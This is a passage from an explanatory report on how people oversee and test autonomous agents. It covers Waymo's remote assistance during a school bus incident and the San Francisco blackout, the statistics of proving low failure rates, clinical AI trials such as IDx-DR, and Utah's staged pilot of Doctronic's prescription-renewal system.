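The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems likely. Waymo allows only overseas staff to work with foreign licences, and this assistant was in Michigan. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which is too short to hide a stop arm that stayed out. The pictures may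 have been poor, or the sight of other cars driving past may have misled the assistant.

Waymo told the senator's office that its cars can reject a remote assistant's suggestion. That is a weak protection here, since the taxi requested help only because it was uncertain. An agent is likely to request help in the cases where it can't check the answer.

The car was right to stop, but it drove on because of the remote assistant's answer. A better design would make it easier for the assistant to keep the car stopped than to send it past a possible school bus. For example, the car could wait until the bus moved off, or ask a second person before passing. Waiting is probably safer, because two people looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake, and it would delay an empty taxi very little. NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's earlier recall fixed its problems with school buses, according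 to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Remote assistance can also work well. The NTSB reports that a Waymo taxi stopped almost immediately in its lane after hitting a student in Santa Monica. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student had already walked clear and had minor injuries. Cruise's taxi, by contrast, pulled over automatically with a woman underneath it.

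Companies differ in how much their remote assistants can do. Waymo says it has never moved its taxis remotely on US roads. Some of its staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that this had happened only in training. Tesla told a senator's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. A delay matters more at that speed, because the car moves 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

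### How many assistants does a fleet need?

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars send requests for help. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose this rate, so any outside estimate of adequate staffing has to assume one.

Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has 25 assistants. Each car asks for help twice an hour, and each request takes an assistant 45 seconds on average. The work would keep 20 assistants busy all the time. Requests arrive at random, so some cars have to wait, but a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of only about 2 seconds. If four assistants are off sick, the remaining 21 can still keep up on average, but the average wait rises to 34 seconds.

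Now suppose traffic lights fail across the city, and each moving car asks for help six times an hour. The cars would send 80 requests a minute, and 25 assistants can answer only 33. About 300 cars would be stopped within ten minutes. The number would then level off at around 470, because a car already waiting doesn't send new requests. Each car would wait about 13 minutes for an assistant. Keeping up with the initial surge would take more than 60 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

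| Situation | Assistants | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 25 | 2 seconds |
| Ordinary day, four people off sick | 21 | 34 seconds |
| City-wide blackout | 25 | 13 minutes |

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the surge in requests created a backlog.

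According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulator, some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others retrieved it. Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

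The power cut made the cars need more help and also made that help harder to provide. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks, and that Waymo had begun recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. This is a common-cause failure, the same kind that defeats redundant computers.

City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says Waymo blamed the same surge for delays on both the hotline and remote assistance. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative had earlier told the regulator that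 stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since Waymo had about five hours between when the first traffic lights went dark and the surge. But Waymo had designed the cars to request confirmation, and it says this rule dates from early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Such a rule may be a reasonable precaution with 50 cars but can block traffic across a city with 800.

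Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Both should help more than hiring staff for a rare emergency. But they are specific to power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood would raise different questions. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, also notes that some taxis were blocking one another. An assistant who deals with one car at a time might tell a car to go when the one in front can't move.

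### Who is responsible?

One argument for keeping a person in charge is that somebody must answer for the result. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. The makers of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine is pointless. If a named doctor signs each prescription renewal, the patient knows whom to complain to, and the doctor has a strong reason to be careful.

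In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human operator can take the blame for an accident, even with little control over what happened. This protects the company and its technology. She compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The Tempe crash partly supports both sides. The safety driver neglected her job, but Uber had chosen to rely on her attention alone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

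How much blame a human overseer bears for a mistake should depend on whether they had the time, information, skill and authority to do better. A doctor who has to approve 400 renewals in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If one of them harms a patient, the clinic that set the quota deserves most of the blame, even though the doctor signed the renewal.

Responsibility can rest with a company instead of an individual. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way it drives. That person still has duties, such as taking over when the vehicle issues a valid request to do so. This is better than blaming whoever was nearest, because the company can change the design.

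### Design rules

The evidence supports some fairly specific rules for developers and operators:

- If a hazard needs a response within a few seconds, automate the response. Bainbridge's advice for very fast failures was to build a reliable automatic response whatever it cost, and not to build the plant if that was impossible and the consequences were unacceptable.
- Ask people to make decisions they are good at, and send them the cases where they are likely to add something. When they do have to check the machine's answer, have them record their own view first, at least in a sample of cases.
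- Test the person and the agent together, including cases where the agent is wrong. Airport X-ray machines do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into pictures of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. That avoids making the machine itself less reliable.
- Let people stop the agent easily, and require more evidence before they can tell it to continue past a possible hazard.
- Limit the size of the fleet to what the assistants can support in a bad hour. If waits start to grow, send cars to park while they can still reach a parking place.
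- Give supervisors regular practice at manual control, and pay them for that time.

Having people record their own view first takes longer, and the evidence that this helps is weaker than the evidence that automation bias exists. A clinic should try it on a few hundred cases before making it compulsory.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, level of autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't apply Article 14 directly to cars, but requires the EU to take it into account when writing future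 vehicle rules.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. That requirement is worthwhile, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial had training in AI and still did worse when the advice was wrong. The article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch, or how quickly. A hospital could follow its wording closely and still have reviewers who approve almost everything, so the safety case should include measurements of how often reviewers catch errors and how often they overrule correct decisions.

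## Testing before release and what the numbers can show

A hospital can use a few hundred test cases to measure how often its doctors catch an agent's errors. Measuring how often a driverless car kills somebody is much harder, because human drivers in the US travel about 100 million miles per death. Before release, developers have to gather evidence from far less driving, and each method of doing so depends on an assumption.

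### How far is far enough?

Suppose deaths occur at a constant rate of *r* per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the developer has to drive so far that a car with a rate of *r* would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − confidence and solving for *n* gives:

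*n* = −ln(1 − confidence) / *r*

At 95% confidence the top line is 2.996, so the distance is about 3 / *r*.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026. A developer would need about 294 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, made the same calculation for the RAND Corporation in 2016. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. More frequent events need much less driving:

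| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The 95% confidence level means that a car no safer than human drivers would rarely pass the test by covering 294 million miles without a death. It doesn't mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safer than human drivers. Many safer cars would also fail. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and a car ten times as safe as human drivers still has a 26% chance of failing.

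If one death occurs, the developer needs about 465 million miles in total to make the same claim. According to Kalra and Paddock, measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% requires data from about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, and their fleet of 100 vehicles would take 400 years to drive that far.

Fleets are larger now, and 3,000 taxis each driving 150 miles a day would cover 294 million miles in under two years. But the company would have to release the taxis to get that evidence, and it would probably update their software many times in that period. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. Crash rates in service are therefore useful mainly for checking the decision to release the taxis after the company has made it.

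### Why testing can't show very low rates

The problem is older than driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testing one unit until it failed would take 10 billion hours on average, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

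Even if engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement, reaching a reliability target can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose chance of failing on each input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

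Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why fixing bugs improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them makes less difference. In one set of test data, the average time between failures became less than 4 times as long after nearly 12 times as much running time. A repair can also introduce a new bug, possibly a worse one.

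Someone who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing can give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing.

A developer's track record provides only limited assurance about its next product. If all ten of a company's earlier products met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) with *n* = 10, gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is acceptable for a vacuum cleaner but too high for an airliner.

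According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Modest safety targets require much less testing. A farm vehicle on private land that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles needs only about 3,000 test miles without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce risk, because people are known to fail fairly often at the work it replaces.

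### Counting events that happen more often

Instead of deaths, developers can count more frequent events such as minor crashes, hard braking or near misses. This assumes that those events predict deaths. US drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, based on Kalra and Paddock's figures. If a driverless car has half as many crashes but each is twice as likely to kill, its death rate is the same as that of human drivers. That could happen if the car avoids bumps in car parks but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian when travelling at 40 mph.

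Comparisons of autonomous and human crash rates also have to count the same kinds of crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite evidence that many human crashes go unreported, and that the true rate may be 382 per 100 million miles instead of 190. If so, a company that records every crash, however minor, would make its vehicles look about twice as bad relative to human drivers as they should by using the lower figure.

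The number of times a safety driver takes over is a worse measure, because it may fall when the software improves or when drivers begin to trust it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that extrapolating the trend in takeovers can help with planning but should not be the basis of a safety claim.

Deciding what counts as a near miss can be difficult. If a monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that analysts have to use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The answer depends partly on how the analysts model the other drivers.

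### What scenario coverage can mean

Scenario testing puts the agent into chosen situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Engineers usually start with a description in words, such as a cyclist overtaking a stopped bus. They add ranges, such as a cycling speed of 5 to 15 mph, and then pick one value from each range to get a test they can run.

A developer that reports 95% coverage could mean several things. It might have tested 95% of the combinations of conditions within the system's operating limits, though there are usually far too many to try. Testing every pair of values takes far fewer runs but can miss a hazard that arises only when low sun, a parked van and a child occur together. The developer might instead have a test for 95% of the hazards it has identified, which leaves out any unidentified hazards. Or its tests might resemble 95% of the miles people drive, in which case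 most of the deaths could occur in the other 5%.

None of these is a failure rate. If a car passes 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from real driving, the formula gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such scenarios. If engineers chose the scenarios because they looked difficult, passing them shows only that the car can handle those 10,000. Salako and Muhammad cite calls for a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop scenario testing and estimating how much risk remains.

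### Sampling dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* is a method for estimating real-world failure rates from a simulator without billions of runs. The team simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrects the estimate for the difference.

Suppose a simulator models cars cutting in ahead of a driverless truck. One cut-in in 10,000 is very close, and the truck crashes in 2% of those and in none of the others, so its true crash rate is 2 per million cut-ins. If the simulator generates very close cut-ins at their natural frequency, testers would need about 50 million runs to see 100 crashes.

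If the team makes half the runs close cut-ins, then 5,000 of 10,000 runs are close cut-ins and about 100 of them end in a crash. Close cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in this sample as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.02 crashes in 10,000 runs, or 2 per million, which is the correct rate. Sampling scenarios at their road frequencies would take 5,000 times as many runs to produce the same number of crashes. In general, each crash is weighted by the scenario's frequency on the road divided by its frequency in the sample.

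*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) gives the main condition, which is that every scenario in which a crash could happen on the road must have some chance of appearing in the sample. That isn't enough if the sample is small. Suppose the truck also crashes in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, because its detector confuses white vans with the sky. The true rate is then 12 per million. The 5,000 ordinary runs have a 95% chance of containing no such crash, so the team would probably still report 2 per million. If one did occur, it would count as two crashes and push the estimate to about 200 per million.

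*Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) makes the same criticism, that the estimate may not settle on an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited. The savings are also smaller for real driving software, probably because testers know less precisely which situations are dangerous. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system on a simulated highway and needed between a twentieth and a half of the usual time.

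### Checking the simulator

A simulated crash rate is only as reliable as the simulator. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles therefore requires manufacturers who rely on simulation to show that their tools are credible.

A team can first check parts of the simulator separately, by comparing simulated and measured braking distances on wet and dry roads and by testing whether the detector misses the same people in simulated images as in photographs of the same scenes. It can then recreate recorded drives in the simulator and see whether the car takes the same path. The strongest check is to use the simulator to predict the results of new track tests before running them, because a team that already knows the results can keep adjusting the simulator until it matches them.

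How much simulator error is acceptable depends on the test. If the simulator gives a stopping distance of 20 metres and the real car needs 21.5, the error hardly matters when the pedestrian is 40 metres away, but if the simulated car stops with 1 metre to spare, the real one would hit the pedestrian.

It is hard to check whether a simulator models other road users accurately. Developers can compare its simulated drivers with recordings of ordinary traffic, but a simulator is most useful for emergencies, and there are few recordings of those. A team can stage some emergencies with dummies, but dummies don't react to danger as people do.

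Finding faults in simulation requires less realism than estimating failure rates. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a crude simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. Engineers can confirm a simulated failure on a test track, but a system may pass only because the simulation was too easy.

### Edge cases from language models

Hodge and colleagues used two language models on a laptop to look for difficult scenarios for a simulated robot, which had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles. One model proposed layouts and the other criticised them, because a model that reviewed its own work showed confirmation bias. The robot then attempted each revised layout 50 times. If it succeeded 45 times or fewer, collided more than 24 times or missed too many tiles, the system generated similar layouts. Otherwise, the system generated a new kind of layout.

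One study compared a robot's performance in 512 obstacle layouts generated by a language model with its performance in two sets of 512 random layouts. The robot completed fewer runs in the language model's layouts. Its typical score was higher there, but its worst scores were much lower, so the method seems to have produced many fairly easy layouts and a few very hard ones. In the worst layout, obstacles were packed around the starting point, and the robot had 89 collisions in 50 runs.

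Testing with these layouts takes little effort and can reveal weaknesses, but the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate because nobody knows how often such layouts would occur in a real building. The descriptions that came with the layouts are also unreliable. The description of the worst one mentioned a clear corridor at the start and a reduced crash count. Engineers should look at the layout itself before deciding what caused the failure.

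### Starting from prior evidence

Developers usually know something about a car before it reaches the road. With *Bayesian inference*, they can express this knowledge as a starting probability for each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities as results come in. Choosing the starting probabilities is difficult because they largely determine the answer when the data contain few or no failures. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

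In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, based on simulation and a simple, verified safety monitor. The least favourable assumption for the other 10% is that the car is barely worse than human drivers, because that would be the hardest to detect by testing. The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1.

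The very safe car has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the slightly bad one has a 47% chance. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is the very safe one, and nobody dies over that distance, the odds in its favour rise from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1 (9 × 0.99 / 0.47). The distance is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence would need 476 million miles without a death to reach the same odds.

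So most of the reduction in required miles comes from the 90%, and the developer has to justify that figure. By the same formula, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the method has to allow for the possibility that a good car would almost never kill anyone, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car isn't a good one.

Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to software updates and new cities. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs to drive about 19 million more. At 80% confidence, it needs to drive about 170 million, which is a good reason to keep updates small and test them thoroughly before using them on the road.

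Records without enough detail can make this kind of analysis too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that makes one error after a long clean run. If the log doesn't show whether the monitor braked needlessly or missed a danger, an assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough further error-free decisions. An assessor with the same beliefs who knows which error occurred may never regain it, because those beliefs allow for a good monitor that practically never makes that type of error. That assessor can regain 95% confidence with evidence that even good monitors occasionally make each type of error.

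*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a long run of successful tests can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in the software if the tests may be correlated and the assessor had too little confidence to begin with. One possible explanation is that a very long run without failures suggests the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions.

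### How clinical evidence builds up

Clinical AI usually goes through several kinds of study. A *retrospective* study runs the model on old records. For the prescription agent, this would show how often it agrees with past doctors, but not what would have happened to patients if their doctors had followed the agent in the cases where they disagreed with it.

In a *silent trial*, the agent runs on current patients' data while doctors decide as usual and nobody sees its output. This can reveal that blood tests arrive too late or that a pharmacy leaves a field blank, without putting patients at risk. It can't show how staff would respond to the agent's decisions.

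A *prospective* study sets its methods in advance and collects new data, often with the agent in use. Without a comparison group, an improvement might have another cause, such as extra staff. A *randomised trial* addresses this by randomly assigning patients or clinics to the agent or to usual care, as the MASAI trial did for breast screening.

Diagnostic studies can be much smaller than road tests because the disease being diagnosed is common. For rare harms, the formula used for road tests applies again. If 1,000 prescription renewals cause no serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 renewals without serious harm.

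### IDx-DR

IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It decides, without a doctor reading the photographs, whether the patient needs to see a specialist. Its pivotal trial, which Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs, and an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes to provide the reference answer.

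The researchers had set targets of 85% for *sensitivity*, the share of people with more than mild disease whom the system detects, and 82.5% for *specificity*, the share of the others whom it correctly clears. Among the 819 people they could fully analyse, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the target. The FDA authorised the system that April.

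The meaning of these figures in a clinic depends heavily on the proportion of patients with the disease. If 100 of 1,000 patients have it, the system would detect about 87 of them and refer about 84 people who don't have it. That is probably acceptable for a screening test, since an unnecessary eye examination does little harm.

Results in routine care depended on image quality and on how the disease was defined. In a Dutch study, also from 2018, only 898 of 1,415 people had images good enough for both the experts and IDx-DR. Sensitivity was 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another. Performance also varies between products. A 2021 comparison of seven algorithms from other companies, using images from nearly 24,000 US veterans, found sensitivities from 51% to 86%.

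Later randomised trials tested whether the system improves care. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an immediate test with the system or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% in the second. Of those with an abnormal result from the system, 64% went on to see a specialist. In a trial at a Bangladeshi clinic, specialists completed about 40% more patient visits per hour on days when the system screened patients first.

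This is good evidence that the system gets more people examined. A system that misses 13% of cases can still find more disease than specialists whom most patients never visit. Neither trial measured whether fewer people lost their sight. Measuring that would take many more patients and several years.

### Testing robots for contact and stopping

Engineers can test some of an industrial robot's most important safety properties in an afternoon. To measure contact force and pressure, they place an instrument where the robot could hit or trap somebody. The instrument has a force sensor, a spring as stiff as the relevant part of the body, a soft pad in place of flesh and a pressure-sensitive film. ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, describes the method.

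Suppose the limit for the force on a trapped hand is 140 newtons, and ten tests at full speed and load measure forces between 108 and 116 newtons. If the engineers recorded only that the robot passed all ten tests, they could rule out a failure rate above about 26% with 95% confidence. The measured forces are much stronger evidence because they are all well below the limit and close together. This assumes that nothing unusual, such as a sticking joint, occasionally produces a far higher force.

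Engineers test stopping performance by triggering the scanner or light curtain and measuring how long the robot takes to stop and how far it moves. Manufacturers often give figures for one third, two thirds and all of the maximum speed, load and reach. The installer should repeat the worst cases with the actual gripper and warm brakes, and use the longest result to set the robot's distance from people.

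These tests don't show whether a camera will detect a crouching worker, and a new gripper can invalidate their results. But for what they do cover, they give a factory better evidence before release than a robotaxi company can get about its death rate.

### What each method can and can't show

| Method | What it shows | What it can't show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free driving | An upper limit on the failure rate of one version in the conditions tested | Very low rates in a practical time | An update or a new city makes the old miles less relevant |
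| Near misses and minor crashes | Changes in common problems | The death rate, unless the link between the two is known | Crashes become rarer but deadlier |
| Scenario tests | How the agent handles chosen situations | How often it will fail in service | High coverage of a list that omits the main hazard |
| Importance sampling | A rare crash rate within the simulator | Dangers that the simulator leaves out | Few runs in places that the team wrongly thought safe |
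| Edge cases from language models | Weaknesses that random tests may miss | How common those weaknesses are | Odd layouts that would never occur, or wrong descriptions |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | How far test results and defensible prior beliefs support a claim | Whether those beliefs are true | Optimism enters through the starting confidence |
| Retrospective clinical study | Accuracy on past patients | The effect of using the agent | Old records differ from today's patients |
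| Silent trial | Accuracy on live data | How staff and patients respond | Good results hide problems that begin when people rely on it |
| Prospective study without a control group | Performance in planned use | Whether the agent caused an improvement | Other changes at the clinic get credited to the agent |
| Randomised trial | The average effect compared with usual care | Very rare harms, or results in very different clinics | A convenient outcome, such as completed tests, replaces health |
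| Contact and stopping tests | Forces and distances for one installation | Whether the robot detects people | Someone changes the tool, load or speed afterwards |

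## Staged release and regulatory approval

Some safety evidence has to come from real use, because a robotaxi company can't demonstrate a very low death rate before release and a silent trial can't show how patients respond to an agent's decisions. Developers can limit the harm from mistakes by releasing the agent to a few people under close supervision and expanding as evidence builds up. In many countries and industries, someone outside the company must also agree that the evidence is good enough to start.

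### Setting the stages

Each stage needs a limit on exposure, a criterion for moving on and a criterion for going back. A plan for a driverless shuttle might look like this:

| Stage | Exposure | Move on after | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 shuttles with attendants, dry days, 15 mph | 3,000 miles in which no attendant had to prevent a crash | An attendant has to prevent a crash (stop and investigate) |
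| 2 | 5 shuttles with attendants, day and night, 15 mph | 12,000 miles, same test | An attendant has to prevent a crash (return to stage 1) |
| 3 | 10 shuttles without attendants, day and night, 15 mph | 50,000 miles without an injury | A shuttle injures someone or passes a stopped school bus (attendants return) |

The longer a new stage is relative to the last one, the more failures it risks. By the formula used for road testing, *n* miles without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 / *n* per mile. If the next stage is *k* times as long, a shuttle at that limit would have about 3*k* failures during it. After 3,000 miles without a failure, a 12,000-mile stage therefore risks about 12 failures, and a 300,000-mile stage about 300. The true rate is probably lower, but this is a good reason not to expand a fleet a hundredfold after one month without a failure.

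Developers should agree before release on the criteria for returning to an earlier stage, because after an incident they have customers and income to lose. The Austin school district asked Waymo to take such a step back by not operating during school bus hours, but Waymo was free to refuse.

Reversing a release also takes effect faster for some agents than for others. A company can park its shuttles within the hour, but a patient who has collected a 90-day supply of tablets may keep taking them until they run out.

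### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah lets AI companies test products under temporary waivers of state rules. Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI system renews prescriptions, is one of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

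A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose, and it has to pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

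The list has about 190 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems to have been applied loosely, because the same memo proposed blood tests for patients taking certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug.

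The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but under the signed agreement, physicians must review every case in that phase, and sampling starts in phase three.

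The state later changed the test for leaving phase one. Under the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the Office's approval to move on. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of contraceptives would show very little about blood thinners. But the rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, so one person renewing several drugs can count more than once.

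The agreement is weaker on the criteria themselves. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but does not set the results required to pass. The Office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but nothing in the agreement automatically sends the system back to an earlier phase.

Utah's newer pilots, in which AI systems diagnose and treat a few conditions such as mild acne, have firmer rules. To advance to the next stage, a system must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases and miss no *hard stops*, which are conditions such as pregnancy that should always block the prescription. After a severe adverse event, physicians go back to reviewing every case.

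### The early results

In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. The system passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. For every 1,000 requests, that works out at roughly:

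| The system's decision | The physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | First reviewer agreed | 655 |
| Recommend renewal | Only the second reviewer agreed | 43 |
| Recommend renewal | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Right to do so | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Too cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it.

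The 22 cases are worrying because in phase two such prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before a doctor saw them, but they aren't necessarily dangerous. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives a missing laboratory result as an example of what the first reviewers wanted. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses, which used a published rating scale, rated the disagreements so far as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

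The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they checked a recommendation instead of deciding each case from scratch, which invites automation bias. The American College of Physicians (2026) seems right to argue that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe to work independently, and to ask for independent, peer-reviewed evidence. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the system's decisions are within the range of ordinary practice, but the doctors and the system could all miss the same drug interaction.

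### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians find no serious error in the first 250 cases. The 95% upper limit on the rate of serious errors is then about 3 / 250, or 1.2%. At that rate, the next 1,000 cases would contain 12 serious errors. If physicians find none, the limit for all 1,250 cases falls to about 0.24%. At that rate, a service renewing 10,000 prescriptions a month could still make 24 serious errors a month.

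The upper limit for a single drug is much higher. If only five of the 250 cases involve a particular blood thinner, five results without a serious error can't rule out a serious error rate of 45% for it. The state's rule about groups helps only if the drugs in each group carry similar risks.

Sampling in phase three would be a weak way to find rare errors. If the system made ten dangerous renewals in a month and physicians checked a random 5% of all renewals, they would have a 60% chance of missing all ten. Checking 10% would reduce that to 35%. Doctronic therefore also needs reports from pharmacists and patients, and should focus some of its reviews on the riskiest drugs.

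### The medical board's objection

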